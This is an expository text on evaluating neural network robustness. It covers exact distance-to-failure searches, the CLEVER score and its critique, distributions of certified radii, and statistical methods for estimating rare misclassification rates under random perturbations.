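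Reluplex answers only yes-or-no questions about a fixed radius, so they found the distance by binary search. An attack supplies the first upper bound and zero is the first lower bound. The verifier then tests the midpoint, and its answer replaces one of the two bounds. On the example network, a search that starts from the restricted answer of 3 would go as follows:

1. At radius 1.5 the verifier finds a failure, so the distance is at most 1.5.
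2. At 0.75 it proves that there is none, so the distance is more than 0.75.
3. At 1.125 it again proves that there is none.
4. At 1.3125 it finds a failure.

Four questions have narrowed the distance to between 1.125 and 1.3125, and each further question halves the range. Carlini and colleagues stopped when the range was below 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A good attack reduces the number of questions needed by making the starting range smaller.

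Their network had three layers of 24 units and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They measured the distance from each of ten images to each of the nine wrong labels, giving 90 cases. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, a strong optimisation method that minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for not reaching the target label. In the 38 cases that Reluplex finished under the L∞ norm, the attack's average distance was 0.042, about 12% above the true average of 0.038.

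That average is reassuring, but in many cases the true distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's because gradient descent had settled into a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues started the attack with a small step towards the true nearest failure, it converged there, but random starting steps helped little. So the usual remedy, restarting an attack from several random points, may not find the nearest failure.

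To test the defence, they compared the true distance to the nearest failure on the ordinary network and an adversarially trained copy, using the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both. The average distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack overestimated this distance by roughly 11% or 12% on both networks, so there was no sign that training had merely taught the network to resist one kind of attack. Bastani and colleagues lacked this evidence for their own fine-tuning. In 7 of the 35 cases, though, adversarial training moved the nearest failure closer, by 12.8% on average.

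The network is tiny, and the cases that finished within the time limit may not be typical of the rest. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports a less favorable result for attacks. It compares the exact distance to the nearest failure for each image with the success of PGD from a single random starting point. PGD was very successful when the nearest failure was close. But for networks trained to resist perturbations up to some radius, its success rate fell sharply as the true distance approached that radius. At the same true distance, it also did worse on networks trained for a larger radius. A developer could therefore make a network look robust by pushing its failures out to just inside the tested radius, where PGD often misses them. Training against PGD could do this without anyone intending it.

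### Estimating the distance from sampled gradients

When exact distances take too long to compute, a tester might estimate a lower bound by sampling, since attacks give only upper bounds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEVER, a score of this kind that works on networks far too large for the exact solvers of the time.

The idea is that a margin can only fall to zero quickly if it is steep somewhere. Let L be the steepest slope of the margin anywhere within radius R of x. A perturbation of size r then lowers the margin by at most L·r, so no failure is nearer than

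min( m(x)/L, R ).

The cap at R is needed because the network may be steeper outside the region that L describes. For L∞ distances, the slope at a point is the sum of the absolute values of the margin's partial derivatives (the L1 norm of its gradient). For L2 distances, it is the L2 norm of the gradient.

If L were known, this would be a proof. CLEVER estimates it:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within radius R of x, compute the slope at each, and keep the largest.
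2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a finite upper limit, to the maxima.
4. Use the upper limit of the fitted curve as L.

Weng and colleagues do this separately for each wrong label, using the gap between the original label's score and that label's score, and take the smallest result. The fit in step 3 is based on extreme value theory. If the distribution of the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges as the number of draws grows, it converges to a member of one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because its upper limit is finite, as L is.

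The example network shows how the score behaves, even without the curve-fitting. In the box of radius 1 around (0, 0), the margin has slope 1 everywhere, so the formula gives 3/1 = 3, which the cap reduces to 1. In the box of radius 2, a quarter of the samples land where x₁ > 1 and the slope is 7, so the score is 3/7, or about 0.43. Both scores are correct lower bounds on the true distance of 9/7, but the larger box gives a worse bound because the formula divides by the steepest slope, as if the margin could fall at that rate from the start.

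On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the average CLEVER score in the L2 norm was 0.72, while Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded at an average distance of 1.50. In the L∞ norm, the score was 0.057 and the best attack succeeded at 0.288, about five times as far. If the scores are valid lower bounds, the true distances should lie between these figures, which leaves a wide range, especially for L∞.

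Some of the scores were not valid lower bounds. If an attack succeeds at a smaller distance than the score, the score is wrong. Weng and colleagues compared each score with two attacks on three large networks for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs. For two of the networks, the score was below both attack distances in more than 96% of cases. For one small CIFAR-10 network, however, the average L∞ score for the easiest wrong label was 0.014, while one of the attacks succeeded at an average distance of 0.013. Attacks can also miss invalid scores, because the true distance may be smaller than the distance an attack finds.

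An older way of estimating L, from the slopes between pairs of random points, did much worse. On the MNIST network with the hardest target label, it estimated the distance to the nearest failure as 0.996, almost the full brightness range, although an attack had succeeded at 0.313. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the line between two random points is nearly perpendicular to the steepest direction, so the slopes along such lines are far too small. CLEVER avoids this error by computing the gradient itself, but if a steep region is so small that no sample lands in it, that region doesn't affect the fitted curve.

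In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected in principle that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit before it reaches the network. This barely affects the labels, so the failures stay about where they were. But the rounded function is flat between its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero. With R = 5, the radius Weng and colleagues used, the example network would score 5, although it fails at a distance of about 1.3.

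CLEVER assumes a function without jumps, so Goodfellow also gave a version of the counterexample that replaces each jump with a very narrow, steep ramp. The function is then continuous and has a finite L, but as the ramps become narrower, the chance that a sample lands on one falls towards zero, and the user gets a high score with no warning. Ordinary computer arithmetic can have a similar effect without any deliberate trick, for example when a unit saturates and its gradient rounds to zero.

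Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they intended the method for designers who can see inside the network. These users know about the rounding step and can treat its output as if it were its input when computing gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two transformations that hide gradients, JPEG compression and reducing the colour depth to 3 bits, and found that the hidden gradients did not inflate the scores. For the runner-up label, the average L2 score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.115 with JPEG compression and 0.102 with reduced colour depth.

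They concluded that Goodfellow's concern could be "safely eliminated", which claims too much. Their repair works when the user knows which part of the network hides the gradient, but Goodfellow had already conceded that such a user may be able to remove the cause. He was more worried about users who don't know it. His basic point also still holds, because a better estimate of L proves nothing about the places that no sample reached.

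The same reply introduces a second version of the score that uses the slope at x and an estimate of the greatest curvature nearby. This avoids assuming the steepest slope from the start, but it requires a network whose slope changes smoothly, which rules out ReLUs. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the second version's scores were not consistently higher than the original's. With random target labels, it averaged 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the original score and 0.264 for the attack.

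CLEVER is still used as a convenient score. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library with CLEVER built in as a metric, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still presents it as a way to turn the robustness question into one about slopes. CLEVER is reasonable for roughly comparing similar networks, provided that the tester also runs attacks and discards the score if an attack succeeds with a perturbation smaller than the score. A tester who needs a guarantee has to use a verifier.

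### The whole distribution of distances

An average distance or a frequency at one threshold can hide how much robustness varies across inputs. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses complete verifiers to find a certified distance for each of many images and studies the distribution of these distances. Each distance, called the "critical ε", is the largest radius at which the network provably keeps the correct label, so for a correctly classified input it equals the pointwise robustness, up to the precision of the search. The distribution therefore gives the adversarial frequency at every threshold.

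They search for each distance on a grid of 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.4, running two verification queries in parallel. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.2, they stop a query about 0.1 because it is now redundant, and if it finds a failure at 0.1, they likewise stop a query about 0.2. This helps because the time a query will take is unpredictable. On 12 small MNIST networks, the search took an average of about 12 queries and nearly two hours per image. Bastani and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds on LeNet. The networks and machines differ, but the comparison gives some idea of how much longer it takes to be certain.

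The choice of threshold radius can decide which network looks better. On the training images, one network kept the correct label within a radius of 0.012 (about 3 brightness steps) for 100% of the images it classified correctly, while another did so for 93%. At 0.04 (about 10 steps), the shares were 49% for the first network and 66% for the second. A developer who tested only at 0.012, a common choice in the verification literature, would prefer the network that is less robust at 0.04.

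The same image can also be fragile for one network and robust for another. Bosman and colleagues compared how different networks rank the same images by distance. The rank correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and was as low as 0.13 for one pair of networks. Images chosen because they are hard for one network are therefore a poor benchmark for others.

For each of the 12 networks, they found no significant difference between the distributions of distances for training and test images. For 11 of the networks, the distances were also consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. They suggest that a tester could use this to reason about unseen inputs without verifying many of them.

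That is plausible for the middle of the distribution but risky at its lower end. They used at most 100 training and 100 test images per network, and a test on so few images can easily miss a real difference. So small a sample also contains almost no evidence about the most fragile image in a thousand, which may be the one a safety engineer cares about. The pattern also disappeared on the test images for both of the MNIST networks they retrained adversarially.

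Adversarial training increased the certified distances in most cases, and not only for the images that had been most fragile. It also made the networks harder to verify. For one of the MNIST networks, about 60 times as many verification queries timed out after PGD training. Carlini and colleagues had found the opposite and could not explain it. In their tests, Reluplex finished 81 of 90 cases on the adversarially trained network and 38 on the ordinary one. The two studies used different verifiers and networks, so neither result necessarily holds for other networks.

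When a verifier runs out of time or memory, the exact distance to the nearest failure stays unknown. Bosman and colleagues then record the largest radius proved free of failures and the smallest radius known to contain one. For the smaller of their two fully connected traffic-sign networks, this happened on 25% of test images after ordinary training and 67% after PGD training. For the larger one, the figures were 63% and 85%. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with PGD training, the verifier could not determine whether a failure existed within any radius tested for 62% of the images.

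A tester in this position can still draw two curves, one from the proved radii and one from the radii with known failures. The true adversarial frequency at each threshold lies between them. But if the tester leaves out the images with no answers, both curves describe only the images that were easier to verify, so the tester should report how many are missing.

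## Estimating a failure rate by random sampling

Counting failures among random inputs, known as Monte Carlo estimation, works on any network, including one whose weights the tester cannot see. For a single starting input, the procedure is:

1. Choose the input model, including the radius and the treatment of draws outside it.
2. Choose the tolerance η and the error probability α.
3. Choose the number of draws n and the number of failures that the network may have and still pass.
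4. Draw n independent perturbed inputs, run the network on each and count the failures, X.
5. Report X, n and a confidence interval for p.

The first three steps must come before the first draw, because the guarantees below depend on it.

Each draw either fails or does not, and the draws are independent, so X follows a binomial distribution exactly. The estimate of p is X/n, and its typical error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a given p and n, this error does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so a million draws give as accurate an estimate for a network with 150,000 inputs as for one with two.

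For the example network with uniform noise in the box of radius 1.5, the true failure rate p is 1/48, or about 2.1%, so 200 draws should produce about four failures. If they produce exactly four, the estimate is 2.0% and the 95% upper confidence bound is 4.5%. The 95% means that if the tester repeated the procedure many times, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above p.

### When no draw fails

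The simplest test passes the network only if none of the n draws fails. If p is greater than η, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than (1 − η)ⁿ. To keep the chance of a false pass at or below α, the tester needs

(1 − η)ⁿ ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − η).

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − η) is negative. For η = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the formula gives 4,602.9, so the tester needs 4,603 draws. When η is small, the tester needs about 4.6/η draws for 99% confidence and 3/η for 95%. A tolerance of one in a billion would take billions of draws, so failures that rare need the methods in the next section.

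This test limits false passes but not false rejections. A network with p = 0.0001, a tenth of the tolerance, still has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4,603 draws. The tester can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures and drawing more inputs. Keeping the 1% limit on false passes takes 6,636 draws with one allowed failure and 8,403 with two. This network's chance of passing rises from 63% to 86% with one allowed failure and 95% with two.

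### Why an estimate costs more

Suppose the tester instead wants to know p to within 0.001, whatever p is, with the same 99% confidence. The usual tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value:

P( p ≥ X/n + ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²), which requires n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.001 this is about 2.3 million draws, 500 times as many as the zero-failure test.

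Most of the difference comes from requiring the estimate to be accurate whatever p is. The variance of a single draw is p(1 − p), and Hoeffding's inequality has to cover p = 1/2, where the variance is 250 times as large as at p = 0.001. If the tester knew that p was about 0.001, roughly 5,400 draws would be enough for the same accuracy. The zero-failure test can use fewer draws because it only passes networks that almost never fail, and it gives no useful estimate for the others.

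The gap also widens as η and ε shrink, because the number of draws required is proportional to 1/η for the zero-failure test and to 1/ε² for Hoeffding's inequality. When η and ε are both 0.0001, the test requires about 46,000 draws and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 230 million. A tester who only has to show that p is below a small tolerance should therefore not start by estimating p to that accuracy.

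### Intervals for a handful of failures

When a few draws fail, the tester needs an interval. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value p_U at which X or fewer failures would have probability α:

Σ C(n, k) · p_Uᵏ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summing over k from 0 to X.

When X = 0, this becomes p_U = 1 − α^(1/n), the zero-failure formula again. Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the bound is "exact" in the sense that its confidence is at least 1 − α for every value of p.

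The formula in most textbooks, the Wald interval, is X/n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = X/n and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It is a bad choice for rare failures. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that when p = 0.005, the nominal 95% interval contains p 94.5% of the time with 591 draws but only 79.2% of the time with 592. If no draw fails, the interval has zero width, suggesting that p is exactly 0.

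The Agresti–Coull interval corrects the formula by first adding z²/2 imaginary failures and z²/2 imaginary successes, about two of each at 95% confidence. The table compares the three intervals after 261 draws, with negative lower limits raised to zero.

| Failures in 261 draws | Wald | Agresti–Coull | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1.75% | 0 to 1.40% |
| 1 | 0 to 1.13% | 0 to 2.36% | 0.01% to 2.12% |
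| 5 | 0.25% to 3.58% | 0.69% to 4.53% | 0.62% to 4.41% |

Brown and colleagues recommend Agresti–Coull for samples larger than 40 and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative". That is sensible advice for general use, where p may take any value. But they also note that Agresti–Coull is quite conservative when p is very close to 0, as a robustness tester hopes it will be. In every row of the table, Agresti–Coull's upper limit is higher than Clopper–Pearson's. After 4,603 draws without a failure, the one-sided 99% Agresti–Coull bound is 0.14%, and it takes about 6,500 such draws to lower it to 0.1%. So when failures are few, Clopper–Pearson has both the firmer guarantee and the lower upper limit.

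For larger p, an exact interval requires more draws than an approximate one. In Thulin's example, with p near 5%, an exact 95% interval with an expected width of five percentage points needs 329 draws. The textbook calculation, which is the leading term of his formula, gives about 292. The extra 37 draws are unlikely to matter if each takes milliseconds.

The table row with one failure comes from *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which describes a method for certifying configurations of language-model systems. One of 261 certified configurations later violated its target, and the table shows the reported Clopper–Pearson interval. That interval is exact only for independent draws, but the 261 cases come from running the same grid of 716 configurations under five random splits of the data, with just over 50 certified each time. Many of the cases are probably repeats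 of the same configurations rather than independent draws, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests.

### Stopping early

Fixing n in advance can waste many draws on a network that is obviously good or bad. Checking the interval as results come in and stopping when it looks good makes a bad network more likely to pass, because each check is another chance for it to pass by luck.

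A network with p just above a tolerance of 0.001 has a 1% chance of no failures in 4,603 draws, which is the planned false-pass probability. Suppose the tester sees one failure and, instead of rejecting the network, continues to 6,636 draws, where the rules for a fixed sample allow one failure. The chance of exactly one failure in the first 4,603 draws is 4.6%, and the chance of none in the next 2,033 is 13%. Their product adds 0.6 percentage points to the false-pass probability, raising it to 1.6%. A third chance to pass, at 8,403 draws, raises it to 2.0%, and six chances in all raise it to 3.0%.

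Each of these intervals would be valid if the tester had committed to it alone, but the tester keeps whichever one passes. If the tester can check the results an unlimited number of times, an ordinary interval will at some point exclude the true value with probability 1.

Some tests remain valid when the results are checked continuously. A classical one compares the tolerance, here 0.001, with a lower failure rate chosen in advance, say 0.0001. After each sample, the tester divides the probability of the results so far at the lower rate by their probability at the tolerance. Each success raises this ratio slightly, and each failure divides it by ten. The network passes when the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 100. If p is 0.001 or more, the expected value of the ratio never exceeds 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

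With no failures, the network passes this test after 5,115 draws instead of 4,603, so the option to check after every draw adds only 11%. Each failure adds about 2,560 draws. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives the condition for a system to pass such a test eventually. With these settings, any network with p below about 0.0004 will eventually pass, and a worse network can pass only by luck. For p = 0.001, the chance that the first 5,115 draws are all successes is 0.6%, which is most of the permitted 1%.

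### PROVERO

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, took another route with their program PROVERO, which divides the error probability among a planned series of tests. The user sets a tolerance η, an error probability α and a slack Δ. PROVERO then answers whether p is within the tolerance, with two guarantees:

- If p ≤ η, it returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − α.
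- If p > η + Δ, it returns "No" with probability at least 1 − α.

If p lies between η and η + Δ, there is no guarantee about the answer.

The building block is a test that separates two thresholds, a and b, with a < b. It draws

N = (√(3a) + √(2b))² / (b − a)² · ln(1/α′)

inputs, where α′ is this test's share of the error probability, and compares the proportion of failures with a cutoff between a and b. The cost depends mainly on the gap. With α′ = 0.01, separating 0.15 from 0.25 takes about 870 draws, while separating 0.100 from 0.101 takes about 4.6 million. PROVERO therefore tries wide gaps first:

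1. It tests 0 against η. If the result favours the lower threshold, it returns "Yes".
2. It tests η + Δ against 1. If the result favours the upper threshold, it returns "No".
3. If neither test settles the question, it halves both gaps by moving their outer ends towards the tolerance, and tests again.
4. When both gaps have shrunk to Δ, it tests η against η + Δ directly.

If the series has at most k tests, each gets an error probability of α/k. The chance that any of them is wrong is then at most α, even if the procedure stops at the first clear answer. For a network with p = 0.3, a tolerance of 0.1 and a slack of 0.001, Baluta and colleagues report that 4,246 draws are enough for a "No" with 99% confidence.

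A "Yes" is evidence only that p is at most η + Δ, the tolerance plus the slack. In one of the paper's main settings, η is 0.0001 and Δ is 0.001, so a "Yes" supports the claim that p is at most 0.0011, which is eleven times the tolerance.

PROVERO reached an answer in more than 95% of cases on 33 MNIST networks and more than 98% of cases on five large ImageNet networks. The verifier ERAN timed out on all the ImageNet networks, and on MNIST it was inconclusive for over half the inputs at L∞ radii above 0.05. PROVERO could handle more cases because estimating a failure rate is easier than proving that no failures exist.

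For the MNIST networks and the setting above, PROVERO needed 80,424 draws per image on average. Baluta and colleagues say this is 687 times fewer than direct estimation, but their baseline uses 12 ln(1/α)/Δ² draws, six times as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires for the same decision. PROVERO needed about 115 times fewer draws than Hoeffding's inequality requires.

An exact binomial test does better than both. If the tester draws 10,600 inputs and answers "Yes" when at most four fail, both of PROVERO's guarantees hold with about an eighth as many draws as PROVERO uses. In this setting, PROVERO's bounds are loose enough to cancel the benefit of stopping early. Early stopping helps much more when the slack is narrow compared with the tolerance and p is far from the tolerance, as in the example with p = 0.3, where a fixed-size test would need about two million draws.

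### PRoA and image transformations

For rotations, blurring and colour changes, the tester randomly samples the transformation's settings instead of pixel noise. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) introduces a sequential test for this purpose.

PRoA counts a draw as a failure if any label's probability changes by at least half the gap between the two highest label probabilities on the original image. Smaller changes cannot alter the network's answer, but some draws that count as failures don't alter it either. For example, if the original probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, half the gap is 0.25. A rotated copy with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 keeps the same label but counts as a failure. The measured failure rate can therefore overstate how often the label changes, which is safer than understating it.

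The two hypotheses are p ≤ η and p > η. After each batch, when the total number of draws is n, PRoA computes the margin of error

ε(n) = √( (0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/α)/1.8) / n ).

The test certifies the image if X/n + ε(n) ≤ η and rejects it if X/n − ε(n) > η. Otherwise it draws another batch, and it stops without a decision if it reaches the maximum sample size. The margin ε(n) is wider than an ordinary Hoeffding margin, which is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − α, ε(n) is valid whenever the test stops.

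Zhang and colleagues used a tolerance of 5%. At 99.99% confidence and with no failures, PRoA needs about 3,830 draws to certify an image. A one-sided Hoeffding bound with a fixed sample size needs about 1,840, and the zero-failure formula needs 180. Being able to stop at any time therefore roughly doubles the number of draws, and using Hoeffding-type bounds instead of the zero-failure formula multiplies it by about ten.

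The table gives the results Zhang and colleagues report at that confidence level for an ordinarily trained ResNet18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The last column is the share of images for which a grid search over the transformation's settings found no failure.

| Transformation | Accuracy under random settings | Certified by PRoA | No failure in grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 35° | 76.8% | 32.0% | 26.9% |
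| Translation up to 30% | 89.6% | 79.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaling | 86.9% | 67.1% | 45.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 18.1% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

Average accuracy doesn't show how many images the network classifies reliably. The network is correct about three-quarters of the time when images are rotated at random, but PRoA can certify a failure rate below 5% for fewer than a third of the images.

PRoA certified 57.8% of 500 ImageNet images for one residual network under rotation. These images passed, so their failure rate is below 5%, although the paper says it is above 5%. The 57.8% applies only to the images tested, and extending it to new images requires a further calculation.

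In another experiment, with α set to one in ten billion, PRoA and an earlier sampling method called SRC were run on the same 500 CIFAR-10 images. PRoA rejected 32 images that SRC had certified and certified 36 that SRC had rejected. Chance errors by PRoA cannot plausibly explain these differences. PRoA's strict definition of failure might explain the 32 rejections, but not the 36 certifications.

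### Networks with random weights

The same counting works when the network itself is random. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from it gives an ordinary network. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) draw many such networks and use a verifier to check each one for a failure anywhere in a chosen set of inputs. The fraction of networks with a failure estimates the probability that a randomly drawn network has one. Only the weights are sampled, so this is still a worst-case test over the inputs. In some experiments they replace the verifier with an attack, which can miss failures, so the estimated robustness may be too high.

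Every draw now requires a whole verification run, so sample size matters more. The standard bound requires 292 draws to estimate the probability to within 0.075 with an error probability of 0.075. Cardelli and colleagues use a tighter bound that requires at most 171 draws when the probability is clearly below 0.1 and 181 when it is clearly above 0.9. Their algorithm recomputes a confidence interval after every draw to decide which case applies. The paper justifies the interval only for a single sample size, so the real error probability may be somewhat higher than stated.

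### Faults to look for in a report

The example network's failure rate varied between 0.3% and 4.8% depending on the noise distribution, so describing a test only as using "random noise" is not enough. Without knowing the distribution, readers can't repeat the measurement or tell whether it applies to their own use of the network.

A tolerance chosen after the test has no value as a standard. A tester who finds three failures in 5,000 draws can legitimately report a 99% upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate. Adding that the network "meets its tolerance of 0.2%" is misleading, because every network meets a tolerance copied from its own result. Choosing the radius or the noise after the test is worse. If a tester tries ten independent settings, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, and publishes the best, the chance of at least one false pass is up to 40%. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy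 and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set both the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before the developer runs any test.

A random sample with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a paper reports no failures in n independent draws but gives no upper bound on the failure rate, the reader can calculate one as 1 − α^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence level. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which studies models of brain circuits, is a good example of how to report such a result. It reports 0 failures in 32 draws as a failure rate of up to 9.1% at 95% confidence (the exact formula gives 8.9%), and its final test uses fresh draws that were not used to select the circuit or decide when to stop.

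Another way to estimate a small failure rate is to fit a curve instead of counting failures. Levy and Perl use a method called RoMA, which records the highest score of any wrong label on each random draw, fits a normal distribution to those scores and calculates the failure probability from the curve. They call the result a "definitive, auditable upper bound", but it depends on the shape of the curve, and they acknowledge that the scores are not always normally distributed. Fitting a normal curve to the example network's margins at radius 1.5 gives a failure rate of 0.6%, less than a third of the true 2.1%. RoMA tests the fit first and transforms the scores if necessary, and with enough draws the test would probably detect a distribution this lopsided. But no test of fit can check the part of the curve beyond the most extreme draw, and the estimate for a network that rarely fails depends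 on that part.

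## Estimating failures too rare for plain sampling

Estimating a violation probability p to within about 10% by counting failures takes around 100/p draws. When p is one in a billion, that is 100 billion draws. Several methods need far fewer because they use each draw's margin as well as its label, and the margin shows how close a draw that didn't fail came to failing.

### Multilevel splitting

Kahn and Harris introduced multilevel splitting in 1951 to study the transmission of particles, and engineers use a version of it called subset simulation. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. It approaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Let ℓ₁ > ℓ₂ > … > 0 be levels of the margin. An input with a margin below ℓ₂ also has one below ℓ₁, and so on, so

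p = P(m ≤ ℓ₁) · P(m ≤ ℓ₂ given m ≤ ℓ₁) · … · P(m ≤ 0 given m ≤ the level before).

If each factor is around 0.1, a modest sample can estimate it well. *SCARCE* (2026) also requires the last level to coincide with the true failure event. The margin meets this condition automatically, but another score might not.

The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs from the input model and compute their margins.
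2. Set the next level so that the fraction q of samples nearest to failure lies at or below it. If that level would be negative, use 0.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of samples at or below the level.
4. If the running estimate is below a floor p_min, stop and return zero.
5. Discard the samples above the level and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
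6. Move each copy M times, keeping it at or below the level.
7. If the level is 0, stop and return the running estimate. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The moves in step 6 are Metropolis–Hastings steps. With uniform noise, each move proposes a small random step and accepts it if the new point is still within the radius and its margin is no higher than the level. Otherwise the sample stays where it is. With non-uniform noise, some steps towards less likely inputs are also rejected. After enough moves, the copies spread over the whole region below the level in proportion to the noise density. Webb and colleagues adjust the step length to keep the acceptance rate near 23%.

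On the example network with uniform noise in a box of radius 1.3, p is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. With q = 0.1 and a large sample, the levels are about 1.86, 0.80, 0.18 and 0, and the factors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.12. A little over half of the first survivors lie along the bottom edge of the box and have x₁ ≤ 1. The margin there never falls below 1.7, so none of them survives the second level, 0.80. The points that do survive it are all near the lower right corner, where the failures are.

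For p = 3 × 10⁻⁷, splitting with q = 0.1 needs seven levels, six contributing a factor of 0.1 and one a factor of 0.3. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per sample at each level, it takes about 7 × 10⁷ network evaluations, while plain sampling takes 3.3 × 10⁸ for a 10% relative error. At p = 10⁻¹², splitting takes about 1.2 × 10⁸ evaluations and plain sampling about 10¹⁴. For a fixed sample size, the number of evaluations grows with log(1/p) for splitting and with 1/p for plain sampling.

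If the samples at each level were independent, the relative error of splitting would be about 7.5% in the first case and 10% in the second. A copy that has barely moved adds almost no information to the original, so the comparison is fair only if the samples are well mixed, meaning that the moves are numerous and long enough to spread the copies over the whole region.

The procedure needs a floor, p_min, because a network may have no failures, in which case the levels would approach the lowest margin in the region without ever reaching zero. Lowering the floor from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁴ only doubles the computation needed to test such a network. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set the floor at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. If the floor is 10⁻⁹ and the true p is 10⁻¹⁰, the procedure will usually return zero even when every step has worked perfectly. A tester should therefore report a zero as "estimated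 below p_min" and give the value of p_min.

### Tests against known answers

Webb and colleagues first used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. They tested 500 properties of the network, all simple enough for exact verifiers to settle, of which 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. With 10,000 samples, 1,000 moves and q = 0.1, splitting found violations of all 172 and returned zero for all 328. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed the eight rarest violations. A plain run took about three minutes, and a typical splitting run took about three seconds. The two estimates agreed closely where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure.

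In theory, a larger q reduces the random error, but Webb and colleagues found that setting q too high biased the estimates, and they settled on 0.1. A larger q needs more levels, and each level probably adds a little error from imperfect mixing.

They then tested image classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 units. On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptably accurate estimates, and 1,000 gave highly accurate ones. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values and needed more moves. For the rarest CIFAR-10 failures, estimates made with 100 moves per level differed from those made with 2,000 by several orders of magnitude.

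The largest network was a DenseNet for CIFAR-100 with about two million parameters. Memory limited the test to 300 samples, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. Plain sampling with five million draws took about an hour and gave similar answers where failures were common enough to count. This agreement is encouraging, but plain sampling couldn't be used to check the rarer estimates. With 300 samples and q = 0.1, only 30 survive each level. After eight levels, all 300 typically descend from fewer than ten of the original draws, so the result depends heavily on the moves.

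The estimates can also show changes that a yes-or-no test would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked the robustness of an MNIST network during training with a provable defence against perturbations up to 0.1. The network was already mostly robust at that radius. Training made it more robust at 0.2, but at 0.3 its robustness began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. Computing the defence's certificates at the larger radii took too much memory.

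### The last-particle test

A tester who only needs to know whether p is below a tolerance η can use far fewer evaluations. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, keep a very small set of N samples, which they call particles, and replace one at a time:

1. Draw N inputs from the input model.
2. Find the sample with the highest margin and make that margin the new level.
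3. If the level is negative, every sample fails, so stop and reject the network.
4. Otherwise, replace that sample with a copy of another one and move the copy t times, keeping its margin below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the procedure reaches a preset number of rounds without a rejection, certify that p is below η.

Each round removes about 1/N of the remaining probability. If the moves produced independent samples, the logarithm of the remaining probability would fall each round by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1/N. This holds for any network whose margins have a continuous distribution. The tester can therefore calculate in advance how many rounds keep the chance of a false certificate to at most α.

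For η = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 1%, the procedure needs at most 64 rounds with two samples. At 40 moves per round, that is about 2,600 evaluations, compared with 46 billion for the zero-failure test. For η = 10⁻³⁰, the limit rises only to 167 rounds.

With so few samples, the test often rejects good networks. By the same calculation, a network with p = 10⁻¹², a hundred times below the tolerance, has only a 14% chance of passing with two samples. With 20 samples the chance is 96%, but the limit is then 512 rounds. Two samples also estimate p very poorly, typically with an error of a factor of about 30 when p is near 10⁻¹⁰. Tit and colleagues report that their method needs four orders of magnitude less computation than that of Webb and colleagues, but much of that saving comes from testing only whether p is below the tolerance, which is easier than estimating p.

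The limit on false certificates also depends on the moves. Tit and colleagues prove, under an assumption about the proposed steps, that the procedure approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as the number of moves, t, grows. The proof doesn't establish how many moves a particular network needs.

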